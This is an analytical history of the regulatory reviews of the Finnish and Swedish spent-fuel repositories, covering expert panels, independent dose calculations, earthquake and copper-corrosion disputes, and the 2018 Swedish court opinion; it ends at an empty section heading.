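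All five subjects appear in STUK's assessment. STUK kept the deadline for the demand on rock stress but gave Posiva more time for parts of the others. The group had wanted some clarification of the inflow limits before STUK approved the application. This seems inconsistent with the group's overall opinion that none of its topics should prevent a positive appraisal. STUK asked for the classification procedures to be ready before construction, and left the main test of the system to the first tunnels. Posiva may have cleared up some points in the nine months between the group's meeting and STUK's decision.

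INSITE had pressed SKB for years on the alternative model of water flow. If water runs along a few channels, more canister holes would stay dry, but the flow at particular spots could be higher. The water would also touch less rock, which the group thought might lower the F-ratio, SITE-94's measure of the rock as a barrier, by a factor of ten. STUK mentioned both the drier holes and the individual channels with substantial flow, but it required less than the group had asked for. The group wanted Posiva to explore the alternative alongside its own model, while STUK wanted alternatives considered at least as a check on whether Posiva's method was good enough.

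STUK was stricter than its advisers about the cavern for less radioactive waste, which Posiva planned to build above part of the repository and which would contain a lot of cement. The advisers were content with a combined safety assessment in the operating licence application. STUK wanted that too, but also required more detailed plans and an estimate of the combined effects before construction of the disposal facility began.

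STUK and the group also differed in emphasis on fresh water. If the present mild climate lasts long enough, rainwater will gradually replace the brackish groundwater at repository depth, and dilute water can erode the clay. The group noted that Posiva expected this could make large numbers of canisters fail, and it asked for calculations that assumed more than 50,000 years of mild climate. STUK thought Posiva's forecast of dilution over the next 50,000 years was too pessimistic because it left out reactions between water and rock. Both wanted Posiva to find out why water in the rock's pores differs chemically from water in its fractures, which would help settle the question. STUK's staff had evidently formed their own view, which was one aim of the decision to keep key expertise in-house.

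The most specific condition concerned the engineered barriers. Posiva had not yet shown that it could install the canister, clay and tunnel backfill as accurately as its design required, so STUK said it would review the installation tests before Posiva could start excavating the deposition tunnels.

### How much is enough

STUK advised the Government that Posiva could build the facility to be safe. In its separate review of the post-closure safety case, STUK (2015) called the analysis sufficient for the construction licence stage but required clearer arguments, better methods and less uncertainty about the barriers. STUK repeated the qualification about the licence stage throughout both documents. Heinonen told the other regulators that the most difficult part of licensing a new type of facility had been deciding beforehand how much is enough. STUK had tried several kinds of issue lists,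 and traffic-light classifications, to work out what Posiva needed to have ready.

The construction licence did not allow Posiva to bury any fuel, so STUK could let some problems wait. The licence conditions suggest a rough principle for deciding which ones. Posiva had to settle matters before excavation if a mistake would be hard to undo, such as laying out a tunnel for the wrong rock stress. It could use the first tunnels for tests that can only be done in a tunnel, such as how reliable the rock classification was. Most improvements to the safety case itself could wait until the operating licence application, because Posiva can rewrite a report at any time.

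The last group included some basic faults. Most of Posiva's performance targets lacked a criterion for showing whether a barrier met them, and STUK admitted that this had made it hard to judge whether the targets were sufficiently justified. Data differed between documents that Posiva had compiled at different times. Posiva did not always state its position clearly or justify its choices. In 1999 STUK's advisers had asked for systematic scenarios by 2010. Posiva had since changed its method, and in 2015 STUK accepted it for the time being but still asked for a more systematic one.

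The best argument for accepting it is the size of the margins. If calculated releases are a thousandth of the limit even with weakened barriers, a scenario that Posiva overlooked would have to be far worse than the ones it included to exceed the limit. But Posiva also calculated that if a rock movement broke a single canister 200 years after closure, the most exposed people could receive about 3 millisieverts a year, thirty times the limit. This case met the requirement because the rules allow doses from unlikely events to be weighted by their probability. As in 2000, STUK judged the argument good enough for the stage, and it asked Posiva for a more extensive analysis of earthquakes.

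Heinonen suggested that regulators might need more shared guidance on what each licensing step requires, and that they could learn from the rules for other nuclear facilities or from other industries. For Finland, the test of the 2015 decision was whether STUK would hold Posiva to the postponed demands when the company applied for an operating licence.

### How close to the applicant

Heinonen's talk recommends that the regulator participate actively before the application, with the aim of "no surprises". This worked in STUK's review. The development programme Posiva submitted covered the same topics as the improvements STUK called for in its safety assessment, so Posiva already knew what STUK would ask for and had planned the work.

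Heinonen ended the same talk by asking, without answering, how closely a regulator should interact with an applicant, on which topics, and where good understanding turns into taking responsibility. By 2015 STUK had been commenting on drafts of the safety case for over a decade. When a company rewrites a chapter to meet the regulator's comments, the regulator later judges a text it helped to shape, and its staff may find it harder to say the chapter is still wrong. Outsiders also cannot tell whether STUK's conditions matched Posiva's plans because STUK had persuaded Posiva or because it had dropped demands that Posiva resisted in earlier meetings.

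STUK's outside experts gave some protection, since readers can compare the advice in their report with the decision. STUK published the report in August 2015, six months after its statement to the ministry and three months before the Government granted the licence on 12 November. But the experts were also in close contact with Posiva. Specialists who had reviewed Posiva's reports for STUK met Posiva at workshops during the review to clarify points, whereas INSITE had ended its informal meetings with SKB before SKB applied. The workshops probably resolved misunderstandings faster than letters would have done. A simple safeguard would have been for each reviewer to file a written opinion before the first workshop, and for STUK to publish these opinions with the consensus report.

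## SSM reviews SKB's licence application, 2011 to 2018

In March 2011 SKB applied for licences to build the repository at Forsmark and a plant at Oskarshamn where it would seal the fuel in canisters. SSM gave the Government its opinion in January 2018, almost seven years later. STUK took a little over two years over the corresponding review in Finland. In 2014 SSM was still aiming to finish in early 2016, according to Anderberg. Some of the delay came from the way SSM had to buy its expertise, and some probably from how much it asked SKB to add to its application.

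### Learning from other countries' reviews

During 2010 SSM held workshops with foreign specialists on subjects it expected to be difficult, including earthquakes, copper corrosion and the erosion of the clay. The last one, on 30 November and 1 December, was about how to run the review. *Workshop on Regulatory Review and Safety Assessment Issues in Repository Licensing* (Wilmot, 2011) summarises the discussions. The speakers included staff of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses in Texas, who described the American review of the proposed Yucca Mountain repository, and Heinonen from STUK. SSM also used the meeting to train newly hired staff.

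One working group discussed the Swedish requirement to use the best available technique, which obliges SKB to consider alternatives and justify its choices. The group was unsure whether the regulators had ever told SKB clearly what they expected, and whether SSM or the court would compare SKB's method with alternatives such as deep boreholes. SSM's staff answered that they had discussed the rules with SKB in consultation meetings. The SR 97 panel had made a similar complaint about the rules on risk ten years earlier. The doubts were justified, because SSM later had to ask SKB for a more conclusive comparison with other methods, including deep boreholes.

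### Almost half the capacity came from outside

SSM drew its 40 to 50 reviewers, including the core of about 15, from the whole organisation. Nearly 40 outside experts provided almost half of the total review capacity, according to Strömberg and Dverstorp (2014) in *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository*. About 30 of the experts and organisations worked on safety after closure. Neither these two SSM officials nor Anderberg gave hours or costs, so SSM's effort cannot be compared directly with STUK's 20 person-years.

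The outside experts reported in Technical Notes, which SSM published with a notice that the views were the authors' own. By September 2014 the series had reached number 71. Hiring outsiders also created a lot of work for the core group, which had to commission the reports, read them and reconcile them with each other and with SKB's answers. But readers can see what each expert thought, which they can't do with the consensus report by STUK's geoscientists.

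### From broad questions to narrow ones

The initial review ran until the end of 2012. SSM wanted to find out whether the application was good enough for a detailed review, which issues were critical to safety, and what was missing. It gave each outside expert a whole subject and a set of general questions, such as whether SKB had left anything out and whether a reader could trace its results.

Bennet had one of the broadest assignments, reviewing SKB's main report of almost 900 pages (*Initial Review of SR-Site Main Report*, 2012). He found that SKB's method followed good international practice. But from that report alone he could not work out how SKB had estimated the number of canister holes in which the clay would erode and the canister fail. SKB's calculated risk depends heavily on that number.

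Bennet also found it hard to tell which documents belonged to the safety case. SKB cited hundreds of references, some from earlier projects, and did not always make clear whether they were part of the application. For instance, its corrosion analysis cited a method from a 1986 paper, although SKB had published a reassessment of that method in 2010. Bennet suggested that SSM ask SKB to list the reports that made up the case. Without such a list, a company can defend almost any statement by pointing to another document, and reviewers cannot be sure which version they are judging.

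SSM concluded that the application was comprehensive enough for the review to continue. For the main review, its staff chose the issues that needed more work and wrote about 30 new, much narrower assignments. One of them, SSM's *QA in SKB's groundwater flow modelling* (2014), covered only how SKB had assured the quality of its groundwater models. SSM's list of Technical Notes also includes work on how phosphorus affects the slow stretching of copper and on the state of the fuel when it goes into the canister. The order matters because an expert with a broad assignment can find a problem that the regulator has not thought of, while one with a narrow assignment mostly answers a question that the regulator already has.

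SSM turned many of the open points into information requests. It had sent SKB about 60 by early 2014, and SKB had answered almost all of them by the end of 2013, though some supporting documents were still missing. In some requests, SSM asked for a minor clarification. In others, it combined several issues and asked for literature studies or new calculations, and in a few, on the copper canister, it asked for new research. SSM published the requests and the answers on its website. SKB could no longer reply "no comment", as it had done for many entries on INSITE's list.

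A single question could occupy SSM and SKB for years. For example, SSM asked about stray currents from high-voltage cables, which might speed up corrosion. SKB assessed the issue, SSM had outside experts review the assessment, and their notes appeared in 2016. Strömberg and Dverstorp thought written requests become tedious beyond a certain number, partly because they start to overlap. When SKB's written answers were still unclear, SSM could call a meeting with SKB's staff and publish its own notes of it. By early 2014 it had done this for the canister and the surface environment.

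In 2013 SSM also brought its outside experts together in five workshops. The copper corrosion workshop included groundwater chemistry and the flow of water through the rock, since both affect how fast sulphide reaches the copper. SSM's staff then held a series of internal meetings to judge whether SKB met the requirements. They organised most of these meetings by period, covering the first 1,000 years, the time up to 100,000 years, and everything after that. Swedish rules are stricter for the early periods, so a process that hardly matters after an ice age could still be important in the first 1,000 years.

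### A peer review in thirteen months

At the Government's request, the NEA ran an international peer review of SR-Site between May 2011 and June 2012. Pescatore (2014), the NEA's member of the ten-person team, describes the process in *The International Peer Review under Aegis of the OECD/NEA*. Michael Sailer of Germany's Öko-Institut chaired the team. Members had to be free of conflicts of interest with SKB. One came from Andra and one from ENRESA, the French and Spanish waste agencies. Neither had a stake in SKB, but a Swedish licence would probably help their agencies argue for deep disposal.

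The team met in Stockholm for three days in May 2011, sent SKB three rounds of written questions, and returned for five days in December to question SKB's staff and visit its sites. SSM managed all contacts between the team and SKB, and its staff and consultants observed the December meeting. SSM put films of the question sessions on its website. SKB and SSM could check the draft report for factual errors but could not comment on its conclusions. The SR 97 panel in 2000 had not allowed even this check.

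The team concluded that SR-Site was "sufficient and credible for the licensing decision at hand" and found no major omissions. It also wanted SKB to strengthen its quality assurance and plan more testing and monitoring. SKB was leaving the research phase, so it had to show that it could produce the barriers industrially with consistent quality.

The team thought readers could generally trace the conclusions in SKB's presentation, but Bennet could not trace one of the most important numbers in the same main report. The two opinions are compatible because the team had compared the whole safety case with international practice, consulted supporting documents and put questions to SKB, whereas Bennet had tried to follow a single result back to its origin.

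The peer reviewers took just over a year to reach much the same overall conclusion that SSM reached after nearly seven. If the Government had only wanted to know whether SKB's programme was sound, the remaining years would have added little. But the team relied on reading and questioning, and it did not judge whether SKB complied with Swedish rules. Anderberg said the peer review was not a formal part of the licensing. The review also could not supply the detailed list of weaknesses that SSM needed for the later stages, when SKB would again have to get SSM's approval.

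### Rebuilding SKB's calculations

SSM's independent modelling began by reproducing SKB's consequence calculations, which estimate the dose to people after a canister fails. One of the teams SSM hired came from the Texas centre whose staff had spoken at the 2010 workshop. In *Independent radionuclide transport modelling*, Pensado and Mohanty (2012) built a simpler model using only data from two SKB reports. It followed 19 radioactive substances, compared with 37 in SKB's calculations.

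In the corrosion case, flowing water has already washed away the clay around a canister. The calculation then went as follows:

1. The canister fails at a random time between about 115,000 and one million years from now.
2. A cubic metre of water collects inside it, and the fuel dissolves into this water over one million to 100 million years. If an element exceeds its solubility, the excess settles out as a solid.
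3. Groundwater flushes out the dissolved part and carries it along a fracture, while some of it diffuses into the rock. The rock's effect depends largely on F, the quantity that SKI had used in SITE-94.
4. SKB's dose factors convert whatever reaches the surface into an annual dose.

Pensado and Mohanty ran this 200 times with random inputs and averaged the results. They then applied SKB's estimate of how many canisters would fail:

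expected dose = expected number of failed canisters × average dose from one failed canister

For corrosion, SKB's estimate was an average of 0.12 canisters in a million years, out of about 6,000.

Their doses agreed reasonably well with SKB's in size and in how they changed over time. The speed at which the fuel dissolves had the strongest influence on the dose at one million years, with a correlation of 0.58, followed by F at −0.47. This ranking was consistent with SKB's. But they had to change some of SKB's published inputs to get a match:

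| Input | What they had to assume |
|---|---|
| Uranium solubility | Almost zero, an assumption SKB had not documented |
| Radium solubility | 1,000 times lower than in SKB's published distribution, in one set of runs |
| Selenium-79 in the fuel | A smaller amount than SKB's data report gave |
| Plutonium's tendency to stick to clay | Weaker than SKB recommended |

These differences probably mean SKB had used values other than the ones it reported, or had reported them unclearly. The radium adjustment, for instance, corresponds to a known chemical effect, and Pensado and Mohanty could not tell whether SKB had included it in its published figures. They also found two half-lives for americium-241 in SKB's reports, 432.7 and 4,320 years. The second looks like a misplaced decimal point, but they warned that it could cause errors if anyone had used both values.

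In this kind of exercise, a modeller who knows the target and adjusts inputs until the curves agree can reproduce a mistake. Pensado and Mohanty reduced this risk by listing what they had changed and suggesting questions for SSM to put to SKB. They also reported a result they could not match. SKB calculated that, after an earthquake breaks the canister, releases of thorium-230 and radium-226 rise and then fall. Pensado and Mohanty calculated higher releases that did not fall, and could not see what would make them fall.

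The exercise also showed that SKB had left out one source of radioactive lead. Radium in undissolved fuel decays into radon, a gas that could escape from a broken canister and turn into radioactive lead within days. Pensado and Mohanty could not say whether the extra lead mattered, so they recommended that SKB work this out. A reviewer who read only SKB's description of its model could have missed the omission, because the description covers the processes that SKB included.

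SSM then extended the work to SKB's "what if" cases, in which SKB had removed barriers to see what each one contributed. SSM's *Reproduction of SKB's canister failure calculations* (2014) recommended reproducing more of these cases. Penfold, working for the British consultancy Quintessa, rebuilt five of them in a different computer code in *Further Reproduction of SKB's Calculation Cases and Independent Calculations* (2014). SKB had assumed conditions that nobody expected to occur, for example that every canister started with a pinhole, or that every canister had a large opening and all the fuel dissolved within 100 years.

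Penfold's results usually agreed with SKB's to within a factor of two to five. In the most extreme case, the releases from the canister and clay agreed within a factor of three, except for iodine-129, which declined faster in his model for reasons he could not explain. He found that releases depended mainly on whether the canister was intact, how fast the fuel dissolved, how soluble each element was, and how quickly water carried substances from the clay into a fracture. The rock did little to delay most substances, but it held back those that stick to it.

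Getting this far took him a long period of trial and error, partly because SKB had spread its data over a long report and left some modelling choices unclear. A short SKB document that listed the chosen values in a few pages was very useful. SKB seems to have later felt the same need for clear documentation. SKB (2025) compiled the transport calculations for SR-Site and the assessment after it, because SKB had to document the work thoroughly to pass the skills on to the people making the next assessment.

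### Changing SKB's assumptions

Both reconstructions took some of the most important numbers from SKB. Pensado and Mohanty multiplied by SKB's count of failed canisters, so if that count were ten times too low, their dose would be too. Penfold had to use SKB's groundwater flows as "black box" results from other models. Agreement within a factor of five therefore shows that SKB calculated correctly, but it shows very little about whether a canister will last. Pensado and Mohanty recommended that the main review concentrate on how many canisters might fail, and when.

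In the main review, SSM's modelling moved on to SKB's assumptions. A 2015 Technical Note went through SKB's corrosion calculations for clay that is intact, partly eroded, or so eroded that water flows past the canister. This was one of the subjects Pensado and Mohanty had wanted SSM to check.

The clearest examples of changed assumptions concern the surface environment. SKB had modelled how the landscape at Forsmark would develop and derived a "landscape dose factor" for each substance, which converts a release at the surface into a dose to the most exposed people. This conversion is the last step of the calculation, so an error in it directly affects the final result.

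SSM first tested these factors against much simpler models. For SSM's *Modelling comparison of simple reference biosphere models with LDF models* (2014), a consultant built these models to see whether SKB's factors stayed within the bounds they gave. The two methods produced significantly different factors, and SSM commissioned *Further modelling comparison of simple reference biosphere models* (2014) to understand why. In a third assignment, *Modelling comparison of alternative biosphere models with LDF models* (2014), the reviewers compared SKB's results with those of a separate model of their own and examined the values SKB had chosen for key quantities.

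SSM went further than STUK, whose modellers had only rerun Posiva's cases. Simple models suit a small regulator because one person can understand the whole calculation and find where a difference comes from. But when a simple model gives a different result from a complicated one, the reason is often that the simple model is cruder.

SSM had less success with new "what if" cases. Penfold's assignment included defining additional ones, but he defined none because SKB's were already so extreme that he saw no obvious alternative. He thought cases with partial or gradual failures would not help him understand what each barrier contributes. That is reasonable for this purpose, but it meant the assignment did not explore moderate failures, which are more likely than every canister having a hole.

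### Experts by public tender

Before the application, SKI and SSM had hired outside experts through single tenders, without competition. Once the formal review began, SSM had to follow Swedish and EU public procurement rules in full. SSM therefore bought similar expertise under two systems within a few years, and Strömberg and Dverstorp compared them from the buyer's side.

SSM first invited bids for framework agreements, which made a supplier eligible for later assignments. Under most agreements, it then held another competition for each assignment, usually among three suppliers. It had to define the task, invite and evaluate bids, announce the result and draw up a contract, and a losing bidder could appeal to an administrative court.

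| | What SSM gained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | New people with new ideas; less dependence on a single supplier | Some highly qualified experts could not bid because the schedule was fixed in advance |
| Independence | Strict impartiality rules, applied to everyone; open access to the work | |
| Running the review | | Slower pace, an unexpectedly large amount of staff time, and less technical discussion with the experts |

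SSM had to define each assignment before it could talk to any supplier. This is awkward in a scientific review, where talking to a specialist often changes the question. Under the old system, INSITE's members and SKI's staff had worked out together what to ask.

It is difficult to know how much of the lost contact was due to procurement, because SSM switched to competitive tendering when a formal application also called for stricter distance from everybody involved. The two groups of experts are also hard to compare because INSITE followed an investigation while it was going on, whereas the new experts judged a finished case.

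The tender brought in newcomers, but it also brought back many earlier consultants. Bath, Geier and Stephansson from INSITE all wrote or co-wrote Technical Notes in 2012, and Quintessa had worked for SSI ten years earlier. SSM was supposed to choose by competence and cost, without giving credit for earlier assignments, but people who had spent years studying Swedish rock were bound to score well on competence. Their return was probably good for the quality of the review.

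### Red, yellow and green issues

SSM started the review with a large database of issues, based on its experience before the application. Strömberg and Dverstorp found it too extensive and elaborate to guide practical work, and the reviewers stopped using it. They thought it might still serve as a checklist when SSM wrote its final report. INSITE and STUK had had the same problem with their own lists.

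The replacement was much smaller and had three categories:

- **Red:** the issue alone could decide whether SKB met the requirements.
- **Yellow:** the issue could decide this together with others.
- **Green:** the issue was not critical for compliance but might be delicate for other reasons.

Reviewers had to discuss an issue with the internal review group before adding it to the database. The group sometimes downgraded a proposed red issue to yellow or green after considering its effect on overall safety. If an issue stayed red, the reviewers took it to SSM's management. Reviewers dealt with issues that were not added to the database within their own subject areas.

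The discussion was probably more useful than the colour categories. A copper specialist may regard an uncertainty about corrosion as decisive until a groundwater specialist points out that hardly any water reaches most of the canisters. The yellow category suits a repository particularly well, because moderate weaknesses in both the clay and the rock could matter more than a serious weakness in only one of them.

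SSM decided not to publish the colours because it expected them to change as new information came in. This let its staff change their minds without explaining each step in public. As a result, outsiders could read the experts' original notes but could not see which concerns had started as red or how the group had decided to downgrade them.

Many of the issues concerned things that SKB had excluded from its detailed calculations, such as manufacturing faults that make a canister leak from the start. Strömberg and Dverstorp found the arguments for such exclusions hard to review because they conclude that a process has no effect on safety, and if that is wrong, the safety case gives little idea of how much harm would follow. SKB did calculate what a leaking canister would release, in its pinhole case, but left that case out of its calculated risk.

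### An earthquake breaks a canister

SKB analysed three ways a canister could fail: corrosion after the clay had eroded, collapse under pressure, and shearing by an earthquake that shifts the rock. It ruled out collapse. Groundwater, swelling clay and a three-kilometre-thick ice sheet could together put about 44 megapascals of pressure on a canister, and SKB's tests and models indicated that the canister would not collapse as a whole below 90.

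Only corrosion and shearing contributed to SKB's calculated risk. Swedish rules limit the annual risk of harmful effects to one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. SKB estimated that earthquakes would break an average of 0.079 canisters over a million years. If canisters broke one at a time, the chance of any breaking in that period would be about one in thirteen.

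SKB started with the expected rate of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more near the repository, and assumed that this rate would hold for a million years. It identified the zones of broken rock at Forsmark that could produce such an earthquake, then calculated how movement in these zones would spread to smaller fractures that cross canister holes. SKB counted a canister as broken if a fracture crossing its hole slipped by 5 centimetres or more.

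The number was low because SKB would leave 100 metres between the canisters and the major zones and would reject any hole crossed by a large fracture. The remaining 0.079 canisters come mostly from cases where SKB fails to notice such a fracture. For these, SKB assumed that the movement had opened a path to the surface, so the rock no longer held back any radioactive material.

SSM's outside experts and staff questioned nearly every link in this argument:

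- SKB had scaled down earthquake rates for a larger region to a circle only 5 kilometres across, which adds uncertainty.
- One expert raised the possibility that several faults move at once, some way from the main one, which would extend the area in which canisters are at risk.
- Others suggested that a "blind" fault might exist that SKB had not detected. The 100-metre rule offers no protection from a fault that nobody knows about.
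- The canister might be weaker than SKB assumed. Flaws of several millimetres in the iron core could matter, and SKB still had to show how reliably its inspections would find them. The core's strength was also less certain if the rock sheared it near the top or bottom.
- Minerals might cement the clay next to the canister and make it a poorer cushion. Earlier calculations for SR-Can suggested that the effect would be modest if the cementing stayed close to the canister.

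SSM held a workshop on earthquakes in 2013, and Pensado and Mohanty's reconstruction also covered the shear case. The dose depended mainly on how fast the fuel dissolved, with a correlation of 0.83. The result also changed with the height of the clay block in the model. SKB had used half a metre, although a canister is almost five metres tall, and Pensado and Mohanty wanted SKB to justify that choice. They took the 0.079 from SKB, so their work did not address the experts' main doubts, which were about how many canisters would break.

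In early 2014 Strömberg and Dverstorp had not reached a final view. They thought SKB could reduce the risk by checking the canisters better and by positioning the holes to suit the rock it found while digging, but that some risk would remain whatever SKB did, because nobody can predict large earthquakes far into the future or know every feature of the rock. In 2016 SSM published another Technical Note on earthquakes, this one about whether heat from the fuel could itself set them off.

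SSM's recommendation two years later implies that it did not regard earthquakes as a reason to refuse the licence. SSM could leave some uncertainties, including many in the shear scenario, for a later step. SKB can map fractures only when it digs the tunnels, and it can test its inspection methods on real canisters before it buries any. But digging will not show how often earthquakes will occur over the next million years, so SSM presumably either accepted SKB's estimate as good enough or judged that a higher rate would still leave the risk acceptable.

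### The recommendation of January 2018

On 23 January 2018 SSM recommended that the Government license both the repository and the encapsulation plant. SSM wrote that SKB had the potential to meet the safety requirements of the Act on Nuclear Activities, according to SKB's *Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommends approval of the Spent Fuel Repository*. This is a weaker claim than saying the repository is safe, but it matches the standard Anderberg had described four years earlier.

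SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, read it more generously, as confirmation that the concept met very high requirements. The court, which gave its opinion the same day, was less satisfied with the evidence on the copper canisters. SSM also kept working on them, and in 2019 it published its outside experts' reviews of further material from SKB on whether the canisters would stay intact.

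## Copper corrosion tests the regulators' judgement, 2007 to 2022

KBS-3 relies on copper because the metal hardly corrodes in water without oxygen, and deep groundwater in Sweden and Finland contains practically none. In 2007 researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (KTH) published measurements suggesting that copper corrodes in such water anyway. One of them, Gunnar Hultquist, had first made the claim in 1986. If the researchers were right, 5 centimetres of copper might not last 100,000 years. In *Socio-technical risk governance through dyadic risk dialogue* (2014), the Finnish social scientists Litmanen, Kari and colleagues thought the controversy might even threaten the repositories in both countries. SKI merged into SSM in 2008, so the documented response is mostly SSM's.

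### What the KTH researchers measured

Copper can take oxygen from the water molecule itself and release hydrogen. If the product is ordinary copper oxide, established data predict that the reaction stops once the hydrogen around the metal reaches about a billionth of a bar. The KTH researchers found about a thousandth of a bar, a million times more. They explained it with a different product, a copper hydroxide:

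Cu + H₂O → CuOH + ½ H₂

The stopping pressure matters because hydrogen escapes from a buried canister only slowly, through clay and rock. If the reaction can build up a higher pressure, hydrogen escapes faster and the copper corrodes faster.

Other laboratories then tried to reproduce the result, and SSM later paid for a review of their findings. The reviewers were John Scully, a corrosion scientist at the University of Virginia, and Timothy Hicks of Galson Sciences, the consultancy that had studied expert judgement for SKI. Their review appears in Scully, Hicks and colleagues (2019), *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information*.

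For the Uppsala experiment, researchers rebuilt the two-chamber apparatus that had produced the high pressures. They first baked the steel chambers, which reduced the hydrogen in the steel, and then found no high levels of hydrogen from the copper. They also detected no copper oxide when they let the hydrogen escape, which would have allowed the reaction to continue. In the Micans experiment, researchers put copper pieces into glass tubes of oxygen-free water. Scratched pieces gave off a lot of hydrogen at first but soon stopped. Canister-grade copper also gave off significant amounts, but Scully and Hicks accepted that this was probably hydrogen already in the metal.

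SKB blamed the earlier results on hydrogen from steel equipment and on leaking air. Scully and Hicks found no clear evidence against this, and noted that nobody had duplicated the high pressures. They acknowledged that many measurements were close to the detection limit and that no experiment had tracked the hydrogen at every stage. But they also listed a 2011 study by Becker and Hermansson, which SSM itself published, among those supporting the KTH claim.

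### SSM hires both sides

When SKB's application arrived in 2011, SSM commissioned two reviews of its treatment of copper corrosion. Scully and Hicks wrote one, *Initial Review Phase for SKB's Safety Assessment SR-Site* (2012). SSM hired Peter Szakálos, who had led the 2007 paper, and Seetharaman to write the other. They argued in SSM's *Corrosion of copper canister* (2012) that nobody could estimate the corrosion simply by adding up the oxygen and sulphide that might reach the copper, and they expected canisters to fail within the first 1,000 years.

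SSM had screened its experts for links to SKB, but it hired Szakálos, who was a party to the dispute. This was sensible because he knew the experiments and had every reason to look for weaknesses. However, SSM could not treat his report as neutral, so it had to judge the disagreement itself.

SSM also paid for experiments, including a 2016 study by Macdonald and colleagues of pitting, in which corrosion concentrates in small spots and goes deeper than it would if spread evenly. Pitting normally requires a dense film on the metal that breaks in places. SKB had said that only porous films would form, but Macdonald's team found that a dense one could form on pure copper, even with less sulphide than SKB thought necessary. They saw a tendency to pitting in pure copper but not in the phosphorus-doped copper that SKB plans to use, and nobody knew why. The study weakened one of SKB's arguments but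 did not show that real canisters would pit.

### Assuming that the critics are right

In working meetings during the licence review, SSM's staff also accepted the critics' assumptions for the sake of argument and estimated how many canisters would fail. *Exploratory what-if analysis of some debated canister failure modes* (Strömberg, Sonnerfelt and Öberg, 2019) describes the method and results.

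They assumed that copper corrodes in oxygen-free water at the KTH researchers' own rates of 10 to 100 nanometres a year. Over 100,000 years this would remove 1 to 10 millimetres of a 50-millimetre shell, so no canister would fail. Corrosion in oxygen-free water, which had started the dispute, was therefore the least serious threat to the canisters.

To estimate pitting, the staff started with the sulphide that can reach the canister as a gas before the clay is wet. SKB, answering an information request from SSM, had put the resulting corrosion at no more than 400 nanometres a year. The staff multiplied this by 25, the highest ratio of pit depth to average corrosion in the literature. A pit would then deepen by a millimetre every century and penetrate the shell in 5,000 years, but only in a hole that stayed dry for that long while bacteria in the tunnel kept supplying sulphide.

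| Assumption | Canisters that fail within 100,000 years | Highest annual dose, in microsieverts |
|---|---|---|
| Copper corrodes in oxygen-free water | None | None |
| Sulphide causes pitting | About 25 | 0.7 |
| Sulphide and tension together crack the copper | About 28 | 13 |
| Faulty welds let hydrogen damage the copper | About 28 | 13 |
| The copper is too brittle to deform slowly | About 2,400 | 352 |

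The Swedish risk limit corresponds to roughly 16 microsieverts a year, and only the last case clearly exceeds it. The copper shell has to bend inwards to close a gap of a few millimetres between it and the iron core. SKB requires the copper to stretch by at least 15 per cent before it breaks. Kjell Pettersson, another of SSM's outside experts, doubted SKB's model of this slow deformation, so the staff assumed only 1 per cent instead. Dry rock protects most canisters at Forsmark from corrosion, but it makes this problem worse, because the clay in many holes swells too slowly for any laboratory to reproduce.

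Strömberg and colleagues stress that the numbers are rough and speculative, and they did not try to estimate how likely any assumption was. The exercise was useful mainly for ranking the arguments. They report that attaching numbers gave the review team a clearer understanding than its earlier attempts in words alone.

### The same question in Finland

Finland planned to use the same copper, but the debate there did not grow until a few years before 2014. Litmanen and colleagues compared Posiva's research programmes from 2003 to 2012 with STUK's statements on them. Posiva's reporting on copper became more focused and extensive. STUK demanded further information, which Posiva had to provide.

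The study found that this long exchange had given STUK a partly consultative role, although STUK acted more strictly as a regulator when a major decision was near. A former head of STUK said that when the regulator intended to decide differently from what a company had proposed, it always contacted the company first and gave it a chance to respond. The public had little or no part in the process.

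The study ended before STUK decided on Posiva's application, so it does not cover STUK's final assessment of the KTH claim. Swedish critics could also put their case to the Land and Environment Court, but Finnish critics had no comparable forum. The lack of one probably made STUK's review faster and its judgement on copper harder for outsiders to check.

### Two opinions on 23 January 2018

On the day SSM recommended the licence, the Land and Environment Court (2018) told the Government that the repository was permissible only if SKB showed that it would be safe in the long term despite uncertainties about the canister. The court named five:

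- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- stress corrosion cracking caused by sulphide, in which chemical attack and tension together open cracks
- hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen makes the metal easier to break
- the effect of radiation on the last three

The second and third included the "sauna effect". Groundwater may evaporate near the hot canister and leave salt behind, which could speed up corrosion.

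In a unanimous statement, the court approved nearly everything else, including the site, the clay and the environmental impact assessment, and agreed with SSM that the risk from earthquakes was low. The court also wanted clarification of who would be responsible for the closed repository.

SSM and the court disagreed less about the science than their conclusions suggest. SSM had also identified canister issues for SKB to resolve in the next phase, mainly pitting, cracking and embrittlement, according to Scully and Hicks. The main difference was timing. SSM could leave these issues open until SKB sought its next approval. The court, applying the Environmental Code, considered that the evidence had to be sufficient when the Government decided, and it refused to take account of research SKB would do afterwards.

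The standard of proof was also strict, though not impossible to meet. The court required a full investigation of the first 1,000 years and accepted some uncertainty after that. It compared the uncertainties in SKB's analysis with those in all the material, including the opponents' testimony, and asked whether the additional ones were significant relative to SSM's risk limit. It recognised that SKB's calculated risk was well below the limit, but concluded that the five uncertainties together were too serious for it to find that SKB had met it.

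Expertise probably mattered as well. The court's two judges, two technical councillors and two special members had heard specialists contradict each other. On oxygen-free corrosion, the court noted that the parties disagreed and concluded that considerable uncertainty remained. A regulator with its own corrosion specialists can decide that one side has the better evidence, whereas a court of this kind tends to treat a serious disagreement as an uncertainty that the applicant has to remove. The court's approach protects the public from a regulator that dismisses critics too easily, but a small group of persistent critics can use it to keep a question open for years.

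Brittle copper, which had by far the largest consequences in the SSM staff's exercise, was not on the court's list. The court mentioned slow deformation among the subjects it had examined, so it had probably heard the argument and found it less worrying. Its list was based on which disputes remained unresolved, and these were not necessarily the ones that mattered most for dose.

### Did SSM's own specialists disagree?

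MKG, an office run by Swedish environmental organisations that opposed the application, claims that SSM's main corrosion expert did not want to approve it and that many others in the authority disagreed. MKG makes this claim in its *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion* without citing a document. It also suggests that this may have influenced the court, but the court's summary mentions no disagreement within SSM.

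SSM's 2012 report by Szakálos and Seetharaman names Jan Linder as the contact person at SSM. In September 2019 Linder, by then a former SSM corrosion expert, signed a critical letter to the Government together with KTH researchers, according to MKG's *Distinguished copper researchers critical in a report ordered by SSM*. These documents do not show what he advised in 2018 or how many colleagues agreed with him. The disagreement among SSM's hired experts is much better documented, because SSM published their reports.

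### SKB's supplement and its reviewers

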